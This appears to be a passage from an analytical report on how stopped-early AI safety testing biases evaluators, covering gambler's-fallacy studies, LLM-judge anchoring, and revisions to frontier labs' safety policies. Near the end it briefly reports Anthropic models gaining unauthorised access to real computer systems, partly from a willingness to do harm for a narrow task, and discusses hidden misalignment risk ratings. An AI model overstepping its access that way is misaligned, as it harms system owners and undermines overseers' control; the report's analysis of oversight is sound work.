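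These problems suggest that the reviewer should begin by rebuilding the sequence of tests: which build was tested, when, what the result was, and what the developer changed before the next test. She needs the failures and the abandoned attempts as well as the final scores. For red teaming, she also needs to know what counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last response, Kaur counts that as one trial, because the prompts are not independent.

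The reviewer next records what is missing and, if possible, why. She should label unpublished results separately from tests that were never run, because pooling can account only for the tests that were never run. Even formal publications can omit important details. Montori and colleagues examined 143 medical trials and found that 94 per cent of the reports lacked at least one, such as the planned size or whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop. Under the medical reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should state why a trial stopped early, who decided, and what part the funder played. A reviewer can ask an AI developer the same questions.

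Missing tests of dangerous abilities need particular care. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the most dangerous ability that any test has detected as a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. Adding a test can raise this bound but never lower it, so gaps in testing make a model look safer than it is.

She can then pool results from the same test on comparable models. She should include the sequences that stopped after one good result and keep first tests separate as a check. If the developer changed the model or the test partway through a sequence, she should make separate estimates for the results before and after the change.

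Missing results call for a range instead of a single figure. In the hundred-model record, evaluators never ran 60 of the second tests. The pass rate on second tests would be 24 per cent if all 60 of those models had failed, and 84 per cent if all had passed. The biased reader's 45 per cent and the correct 60 per cent both lie within this range, and choosing between them requires an assumption about whether results are independent.

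Anyone who relies on the estimate should be able to see assumptions of this kind. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including the assumption that evaluators have brought out a model's full abilities. Under this proposal, a developer that can't defend its assumptions could not use the results to argue that a model is safe.

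The reviewer can also work out how many unreported failures would change her conclusion. Suppose she requires a pass rate of at least 50 per cent and has 84 passes in 140 tests. With 28 unreported failures, the rate would be exactly 50 per cent (84/168), and a 29th would take it below her requirement. She can then ask the developer how many runs it left out.

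## Do evaluators expect results to reverse?

He's loop works only if readers expect more reversal than there is. Most of the field evidence for this belief comes from people who judge one case after another, and it records their decisions rather than their expectations. The difference matters for AI records because either the grader or the reader of the results could have the bias. If a grader leans against the previous result, the scores will reverse a little, and a reader who expects a little reversal will be right. Pessimism arises only when the reversal the reader expects (γ) exceeds the true reversal (r).

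### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, tested whether professionals are less likely to say yes just after saying yes. Their largest legal sample covers 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 US immigration judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assign these cases to judges at random, and judges hear them in order of arrival, so a weak case should be no more likely after a strong one.

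In Chen and colleagues' study, judges granted asylum in 29 per cent of cases. Other things being equal, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it after a grant than after a denial. The gap was 3.3 points when the analysis excluded judges who nearly always decided the same way and covered only similar cases heard on the same day. In that group, about 1.6 per cent of decisions would have gone the other way without the effect. The effect was weaker among more experienced judges.

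The second setting was an experiment with Indian loan officers (188, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*). In each session, an officer approved or rejected six old loan applications in random order. When the experimenters paid a flat sum for every approval, officers were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the one before. Among officers who usually approved 30 to 70 per cent of loans, the gap was 23 points, but it shrank to about 5 when the experimenters paid more for accuracy.

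Baseball umpires provided the most precise test, because a tracking system records where each pitch went. In about 1.5 million calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous called pitch, even for pitches in the same place. In slides with the same title, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) put the effect at 3.5 points for consecutive calls on pitches near the edge of the strike zone and 0.2 points for obvious ones.

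All three effects are therefore strongest when the decision is close or the incentive to get it right is weak. An automatically marked test leaves a grader little room for judgment, whereas someone deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful faces closer decisions, more like an umpire judging a pitch at the edge of the strike zone.

### Other reasons to lean against the last decision

A judge who has just granted one case may deny the next without believing that a weak case was due, because an ordinary case may look poor after a very strong one. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. It would not mislead someone who reads a record of scores, because it does not change what people expect from results that nobody has seen.

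If contrast were the cause, a very strong previous case should have a larger effect than one that only just succeeded. After accounting for the previous decision, Chen and colleagues found no such pattern among judges or loan officers. But they measured case quality imperfectly and say they cannot rule contrast out.

Quotas are a less convincing explanation. None of the three groups had an official quota, and a private one should make people respond to the number of recent approvals, whatever their order. The asylum judges did respond to the order. They were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a denial and then a grant than after two denials, but showed no clear difference between a grant and then a denial and two denials. The loan officers did not show this pattern, although their sample was much smaller.

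Another complication in the loan experiment is that good and bad loans really did tend to alternate. The experimenters had tried to put four good loans and two bad ones in each session. After a good loan, three of the other five were good, and after a bad loan, four of the other five were. The chance of a good loan was therefore 20 percentage points lower after a good loan than after a bad one, so an officer who expected reversals would have been right. Chen and colleagues reply that the officers believed the loans came at random from a large pool. Officers who had spotted the pattern should also have used it most when accuracy paid best, but that was when the effect was weakest.

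Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, studied 9,323 interviews of applicants to an American business school, conducted by 31 interviewers. When an interviewer's earlier scores that day averaged one standard deviation higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower on a five-point scale. This is the admissions study He cites as evidence of what interviewers expect, but it measured only the scores they gave.

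Simonsohn and Gino looked for contrast effects in the interviewers' separate ratings of qualities such as communication and teamwork. Earlier ratings had no significant effect on later ones, which counts against contrast. They suggest that interviewers try to make each day's scores look like the usual mix. An interviewer might do this because of the gambler's fallacy, thinking that a weak applicant is due. She might also do it without committing the fallacy, because she applies a long-term target to each day or worries about how a run of high scores would look to her employer.

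Gino had obtained the interview data from the school, and Simonsohn, with two other colleagues, later questioned data in some of her other papers. In Many Co-Authors' *Daily Horizons* (2023), a web page about where the interview data came from, Simonsohn reports a partial check that found no sign of tampering. He could not compare his copies with the original records because the school no longer had access to them.

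### What job seekers expect

Job seekers provide more direct evidence, because researchers asked them about the future. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2021) used two surveys of unemployed Americans, one of 948 people across the country and the other of 2,384 in New Jersey. Each survey asked its respondents several times how likely they were to find work soon. If anything, people gave slightly higher chances the longer they had been out of work.

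The gambler's fallacy predicts this, since a job might seem due after a long run of rejections. Job hunting is also a search problem like the one in He's model. But Mueller and colleagues explain the answers differently. They find that people underestimate how much job prospects differ from person to person. Those with poor prospects stay unemployed longest and do not lower their expectations, so the long-term unemployed are too optimistic on average. By their estimate, this sorting accounts for about 85 per cent of the fall in job-finding rates over time, although the margin of error is wide. One person's chances may therefore change little, and a small rise in expectations could come from searching harder.

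The survey does not test He's prediction of pessimism, which is about people who learn about a market from other people's unfinished searches. The job seekers in the survey were judging their own chances.

### How short records seem to confirm the fallacy

Miller and Sanjurjo identify a reason why experience may not cure people of a false belief about luck. The bias described earlier makes short sequences of independent events seem to reverse. Three flips of a fair coin show how this bias arises. The table lists the eight equally likely sequences and counts the flips that come straight after a head.

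| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

The last two sequences have no flip after a head, so they are excluded from the average. The shares for the other six add up to 2.5, so their average is 2.5/6, or 5/12. Yet the table contains eight flips that follow a head, and four of them are heads, which gives the correct share of one half. The average is too low because it gives every sequence equal weight. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but it counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail.

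By symmetry, the average share of heads after a tail is 7/12. Someone who forms an impression of each sequence and then averages those impressions would conclude that heads are 17 points less likely after a head than after a tail. The reader of the hundred made-up models believed in a 25-point gap. She could have formed much of that belief by carefully reading short records, one model at a time.

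Longer records mislead less. With a fair coin, the average share of heads among flips that follow a head is 0.445 for records of ten flips, 0.474 for twenty and 0.495 for a hundred. AI safety records tend to be short, with two or three rounds of testing for each model, so an evaluator who has read many of them may believe the gambler's fallacy more confidently than a newcomer does.

The same trap could have produced false evidence of the fallacy in the field studies, but the researchers took precautions. Chen and colleagues avoided comparing each decision with the same person's average in their main analysis, because that comparison creates a false reversal when sequences are short. Simonsohn and Gino shuffled each interviewer's interviews 100 times and repeated their analysis. The average effect was −0.002 per point in the shuffled data, compared with −0.088 in the real order.

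### Readers who forget what is missing

Laboratory experiments on selected data have mostly studied selection neglect. In Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated an average from numbers selected to agree with their first guess. They had enough information to allow for the missing numbers, but many averaged only the ones they saw. In an investment game run by Kai Barron, Steffen Huck and Philippe Jehiel, players could learn from the results of projects that others had funded, but not from projects that others had turned down. Players tended to treat the funded projects as typical, and they invested too much.

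He distinguishes this mistake from the one in his model, where managers know that a good candidate ends the search and that later candidates are therefore missing from the record. Their mistake is a false belief about what those candidates would have been like.

The two mistakes need different remedies. Publishing the stopping rule would help a reader who forgot about the missing results, but not He's managers, who already know the rule. Evidence that results are independent would help the managers, but it would not stop someone from averaging only the final scores. When testing stops after good results, the two mistakes bias the estimate in opposite directions, so a reader who makes both could get roughly the right estimate by accident.

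### When the grader is a language model

Developers now use language models to mark test answers, often many at a time. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6 per cent of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0 per cent of those that followed a rejection.

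Part of this gap could come from the design, as in the loan experiment. After the model accepts a good proposal, 29 remain, and a slightly smaller share of them are good. If a model always gave the same proposal the same verdict, this would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. But Li and Ding fitted a statistical model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and an acceptance still made the next acceptance less likely for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect lasted three proposals.

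These judges behaved like the immigration judges, and the same explanations apply. A model may be comparing each proposal with the last or trying to accept a certain share. Whatever the cause, the verdicts show a small but real tendency to reverse. Li and Ding show that shuffling the order and averaging the scores can still identify the best single item but may rank two groups wrongly. Extra runs do not remove this error, which could matter when a developer compares an old model's answers with a new one's.

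A model judge that sees an earlier score may repeat it rather than reverse it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version of the task, they told the judge that the text was a revision and gave it a randomly chosen failing score as the previous result. Seven of the eight models then gave the same texts lower scores on average. The pass rate fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not clearly change for two of the Llama models. They tested a warning to ignore the extra information on one model and task, and it did not reduce the effect on scores.

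This setup is close to a safety test that a developer repeats only after a failure. Suppose a model judge marks the 40 second tests in the hundred-model record, and having access to each earlier failure lowers its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The record would then contain about 18 passes instead of 24. A reader who thinks the tests are independent would put the pass rate on second tests at 0.46 instead of 0.60, and one who expects a 15-point rebound would put it at 0.31. Both readers would attribute to the tested models a persistence that came from the judge.

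Evidence on long runs of verdicts is harder to interpret. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a conversation history made up mostly of "yes" or mostly of "no" verdicts, then asked for a verdict on a new item. The history shifted the answers by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit concludes that models follow their earlier verdicts, but the average bias score is negative, which the paper defines as a move away from them. The size of the shift is therefore more informative than its direction. Temkit's advice to start a new conversation for each item makes sense whichever direction is correct.

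*CogBias* (2026) cites 2023 experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues in which GPT models committed the gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played slot machines and, after a run of losses, sometimes wrote about hot or cold streaks, although each spin was independent. A belief in streaks can lead a player to expect either a reversal or a continuation, so it does not determine the sign of γ.

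### An experiment with AI evaluators

None of these studies gave people a censored record and asked what they concluded from it. Researchers could do this with people who run or review AI safety tests. Each participant would see 100 developers' safety scores for the first build of a model. These scores would average 60, with a standard deviation of 10. One group would also see a second build's score for every developer. The other group would see the same record, but without the second score wherever the first was 60 or higher. A computer would draw all the scores independently from the same distribution.

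Before showing the record, the researchers would ask what second score each participant expects after a first score of 50 and after one of 70. Someone who answers 65 and 55 expects the second score to fall by 10 points when the first rises by 20, so her γ is 0.5. After she has read the record, she would answer two more questions:

- If 100 new developers all made a second build, whatever the first one scored, how many of the second builds would score 60 or more?
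- What is the lowest score at which you would release a first build, if the alternative were to discard it and release the second?

The correct answers are 50 builds and a score of 60. The researchers would pay participants for accurate estimates and for the scores of the builds they release, so the bar would be relative, as in He's model.

The table shows the results of his formulas for the group with the censored record. The last two columns give the total number of participants, across both groups, needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. These totals are based on assumed standard deviations between people of 20 builds for the first question and 5 points for the second, which a pilot study would have to check.

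| Believed reversal (γ) | Predicted number of builds scoring 60 or more | Predicted bar | Participants needed to detect the lower estimate | Participants needed to detect the lower bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 59.3 | 1,260 | 1,490 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 58.7 | 330 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 57.3 | 65 | 110 |

About 450 participants would be a reasonable start, since that is enough to detect both effects if γ averages 0.2. Fewer specialist evaluators than that may be willing to take part, so the researchers might also recruit analysts from other fields and compare them with the specialists. Some participants will probably expect builds from the same developer to resemble each other, which gives them a negative γ and should make them too optimistic. The researchers should also test whether the gap between the groups grows with γ, because an average across all participants could hide two opposite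 errors.

Selection neglect would instead make estimates too high. For example, someone who averages only each developer's last score in the censored record gets 64. A third group could see the censored record and be told that a computer drew every score independently. If the pessimism disappears in that group, a false belief about luck probably caused it.

Researchers could give language models the same test and generate a new record for each trial. They should base the margin of error on the number of records, not the number of answers, because asking a model the same question a hundred times provides little new evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly based their margins of error on the 20 texts rather than the 185,271 valid answers.

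So far, the experiment covers only the first step of the loop. To test the feedback, the researchers would use the bar that one group chose to censor the record shown to the next. With γ = 0.5, He's formulas predict that the bar would fall from 57.3 to 56.8 in the second round, and detecting a drop that small would take about 2,300 participants.

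## Has a bar been lowered, and did the record cause it?

The largest AI developers have rewritten their safety policies several times since 2023, and critics say that some of the new versions demand less. If He's loop contributed to any lowering, evaluators who lowered a bar should have said in the companies' explanations that further work was unlikely to produce a safer model, and cited second attempts that had disappointed them. Bars should also be lowest where earlier evaluators stopped testing soonest.

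The size of the reader's error explains the last prediction. When γ = 0.5 and the right bar is 0, He's formulas put readers' own bar at −0.10 if their predecessors stopped at scores of 1 or more, −0.27 if they stopped at 0 or more, and −0.51 if they stopped at −1 or more. The last group's bar is higher than its predecessors' but still much too low. A rising bar therefore doesn't rule out the loop, so a reviewer should compare the bars of similar teams with different records.

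A team can also have good reason to set a low bar. Suppose it reads the record correctly, but a rival is about to release a model and each extra round of work loses the team 0.27 standard deviations of advantage. Its right bar is −0.27, the same as that of the first biased cohort in the worked case. The hurried team would release the same builds as a team in that cohort, but their forecasts would differ. After a first build that just reaches the bar, the hurried team expects a replacement to average 0, while the biased team expects −0.27.

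### What Anthropic changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original promise as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026, *Version 3.0* of the policy separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Four smaller revisions followed, ending with *Version 3.4* in July.

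| | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | No training or deployment unless other measures make the risk acceptable | A promise to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Security once AI dramatically speeds up AI research | At least enough to stop theft by state-level attackers | High security recommended for the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious research projects |
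| Published assessments | Key materials on testing and deployment | A risk report every three to six months |
| Outside scrutiny | Input from experts | Full review if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations: when it clearly leads the race to a highly capable model, and when every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If a close competitor has weak protections, Anthropic may still pause, but it has not promised to.

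Anthropic's main reason is that no single developer controls the total risk. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that governments had acted slowly and that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. It added that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that the highest level of security was not yet achievable.

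The capability thresholds, which set how dangerous a model must be before stronger protections apply, have changed too. Raising one lowers the bar for safety. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team with expert backing, but the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of COVID-19. A model now has to replace expertise that only a few leading specialists have, but damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The change in expertise raises the threshold and the change in damage lowers it, so the overall direction isn't clear.

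### Whether Anthropic lowered its bar

Karnofsky (2026) defends the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, readers who took the commitments as binding had misread them.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that in version 3 the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters on biological information and support for California's SB 53.

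Calvin is right about the promise, because a company that says it will stop unless the risk is acceptable sets a higher bar than one that says it may stop. The risk reports and outside reviews are real additions, but they don't restore the higher bar, because a reviewer can criticise a release but can't prevent it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's first risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision.

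It is harder to establish whether the change has affected a model, but it may have started to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Under version 2.2, a model able to cause such an acceleration would have needed at least security against theft by state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic recommends strong security to everyone but does not promise to achieve it before going ahead.

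In the same month, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The commitment in its written policy had weakened, but the company was then acting more strictly than the policy required. A reviewer who looked only at the policy, or only at the releases, would misjudge the other.

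### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version replaced that threshold with a judgment about whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this out of its list of changes.

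The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has actually changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI argues that strict safeguards on one model achieve less when a similar model is available without them. But each company could use another's release to justify its own. Requiring stronger safeguards than the competitor's slows this decline without stopping it, since a company can keep lowering its safeguards as long as the competitor's fall too.

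Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. But in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it tracks, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list. A general loss of confidence in safety work would not explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions on such closely related abilities.

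### How the loop's predictions fare

Anthropic's doubts about the strictest safeguards come closest to the first prediction, because the company said further work might not succeed. But it was pessimistic only about working alone, and expected governments and other developers to make a difference. By contrast, a hiring manager in He's model thinks the next candidate will probably be poor, regardless of who else is hiring.

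Anthropic was also fairly optimistic about work it could do itself. In February 2026 it gave its red team until January 2027 to match or beat its bug bounty participants, and had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October. A reviewer can't infer much about the company's other forecasts from one early success, but a team discouraged by its record would be less likely to set such a goal.

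The second prediction fits the evidence less well, because Anthropic did not cite failed retests when it explained version 3.0. It reported that the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 had been feasible at reasonable cost. The long study it mentioned was a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

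No one can properly test the third prediction with three companies, because the test would require teams that differ in how soon they stop but have similar models, competitors and legal duties. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI differ in all of these, and by early 2026 all three had made some commitments depend on what other developers do.

### Competition

Competition is the rival explanation with the most direct support, because the companies themselves give it as a reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom very real, although he thinks good examples can counteract it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of its research.

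In He's terms, competition raises the cost of another round, and someone who read the record correctly would respond by lowering a relative bar. Competition also explains why Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead but not when a careless rival is close behind. The loop doesn't explain this difference, since a misleading record would mislead a company in front just as much.

Competition can't explain everything. Mowshowitz concluded in October that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and a month later the company paused its releases. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

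### Ambiguous thresholds and saturated tests

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its threshold for AI research. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development, and in March 2025 it split this into two levels. Under version 3.0 of its policy, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of past progress into one. Later versions compare the overall pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In July 2026 the company also excluded cases where AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes.

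In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold without seeming harmful, a leading company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July revision took effect a week before the date on which, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the threshold had plausibly already been crossed. Though the timing could look suspicious, Anthropic did not use the revision to avoid the threshold, and announced in November that it had met it.

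The threshold was also hard for outsiders to judge. It requires the pace of progress to double, and METR calculated from the company's private figures that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's later report that the company had crossed it.

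Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous whenever it couldn't show otherwise. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. As the tests became less conclusive, the old rule would have required expensive protections more often, including for models that might not have needed them. That gave the company a reason to change the rule even if it thought nothing had become more dangerous.

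Saturated tests, on which models do too well to be told apart, add to the problem. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the same difficulty with AI research, where the company's best task-based tests had saturated and its "low" rating carried less conviction than before.

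Saturation hides results at the top of the scale, which leaves evaluators unsure about the model they are testing. In He's model, evaluators know how good the first candidate is but misjudge the second. Harder tests would help with saturation but would not correct that misjudgment.

### Growing comfort after uneventful releases

Sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters after earlier flights. Each time they judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules but had gradually come to accept more damage.

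The evidence they discussed the night before the launch also left out the flights without seal damage. They compared the seven flights with damage and saw no clear connection between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder, and it was much colder than that on the morning Challenger took off.

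Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this kind of comfort in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people assessed a manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or survived a serious fault by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk.

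A calculation shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose one in five dangerous events causes serious harm, and a developer has a dangerous event on either 25 per cent or 5 per cent of its releases. Someone initially thinks the two rates are equally likely, then sees ten releases, three with near misses and none with serious harm. If she counts all ten as successes, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent. If she counts the near misses as dangerous events, it rises to 96 per cent.

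This kind of comfort makes the present model look safer than it is, whereas He's loop makes the next model look worse. Comfort can therefore weaken even an absolute bar, because a dangerous model may appear to meet it.

The best evidence of such drift in AI policy may come from 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its own compliance. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety buffer its policy required. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. This looks like Vaughan's pattern, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses and had another reason for the longer interval, since frequent deadlines had led to hurried tests.

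More recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That is reasonable if the earlier models received enough scrutiny, but a record of releases without incident can't show this by itself. The company nonetheless raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also revised its February verdict on biological risk after discovering an 11-month gap in its filters. Neither change would be expected if the company were growing steadily more comfortable.

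Anthropic's accounts of its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems also differ. A letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, attributed incidents of this kind to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second account treats the incidents as evidence about the models, whereas Dillon and Tinsley's participants failed to treat a near miss as evidence in this way.

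### What the public documents can show about cause

A company's stated reasons show what it is prepared to defend in public. They can't rule out He's loop, since a team that had misread its record wouldn't know that it had. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the loop influenced a policy. She thinks the company would mention disappointing retests 30 per cent of the time if the loop had influenced the policy, and 5 per cent if it had not. If the company doesn't mention them, her estimate that the loop influenced the policy falls only to 16 per cent.

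She could learn more by asking what the team expects and what would change its mind.

| Explanation | What the team expects | What should raise the bar again |
|---|---|---|
| The loop | Too little from another round | Results of tests that continued after a pass |
| Competition | Possibly a better model, but at too high a cost | A delay by rivals, or a rule that binds everyone |
| Ambiguous thresholds | Continued disagreement about which rules apply | A clearer threshold |
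| Saturated tests | More high scores that settle nothing | Harder tests |
| Growing comfort | Too little harm from the present model | A serious incident, or a proper count of near misses |

Several explanations may be true at once. A team under competitive pressure has less time to test, so it leaves a thinner record, and a later evaluator who reads that record may underestimate what another round of testing would achieve. Competition would then have lowered the bar first and thin records would have kept lowering it, though the company might publicly mention only competition.

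Outside reviewers can see more than the public, within limits that the company sets. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its later study of AI research at the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

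The redacted material included forecasts for future models. To test for the loop, a reviewer would need safety forecasts written before each round of work, and the results of that round. If the forecasts were too high after the worst failures and too low after results just short of the bar, the record would be a plausible cause. If the forecasts were accurate and the team released the model anyway, the reviewer should look for another cause.

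## Choosing when to stop and what to publish

Before testing starts, a team still controls when testing stops and what goes into the record, so it can prevent errors that later reviewers can only estimate. It has six choices, and it may need several of them because they correct different errors.

### Fix the bar before testing

The easiest step is to write down, before anyone sees a result, the score a model must reach, and to base that score on acceptable risk rather than on what another round might bring. As explained earlier, an absolute bar like this stops pessimism from building up. Writing it down first also stops a team that sees a score of 58 from then setting the bar at 55.

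*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers following it would report which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before or after the test. In one example, a developer registers a threshold of 60 per cent with an outside party before testing. A lower score is strong evidence that the model can't solve laboratory problems like an expert, because science undergraduates score 60 per cent on the same test. A higher score is only slight evidence that it can, and leads to further testing.

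Fixing the threshold in advance doesn't make the record complete. In this example, testing still stops after a reassuring score, as in the screening tests described earlier.

The main drawback of a fixed bar is that it may be in the wrong place. In the worked example from He's model, where the right bar is 0, a bar fixed at 0.34 loses as much average quality as the loop's final bar of −0.34. A team therefore needs a way to correct the bar. It could allow changes only between models, and only for reasons other than the difficulty of reaching the old bar.

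### Stop when the score is precise enough

A team that stops testing as soon as the score looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run. It can largely avoid this by stopping when it knows the score precisely enough, whether the score is good or bad.

Pilditch's optstop software, which AISI released in August 2026, tracks the range that has a 97 per cent probability of containing the true score. It stops testing when that range is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. A fallback rule stops testing when recent results have hardly narrowed the range, since further results would add little. The software applies both rules to single questions, which it can stop repeating, and to whole benchmarks. If neither rule is met, the test runs to its planned end.

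Pilditch ran each of the nine trials in full, asking about 200 questions ten times each, and then worked out where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of runs. Three of the trials were pass-or-fail tests that used mathematics problems from MATH, science questions from GPQA Diamond and general questions from MMLU. The other six used WritingBench, with different limits on answer length to produce poor, middling and good scores. The saving averaged 73 per cent on the pass-or-fail tests and was higher on WritingBench, at 95 per cent, because its continuous scores carry more information than a pass or a fail.

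None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability or involves the long, multi-step tasks that AI agents carry out. The lowest success rate was about 5 per cent, so optstop never applied the extra caution it uses below 1 per cent.

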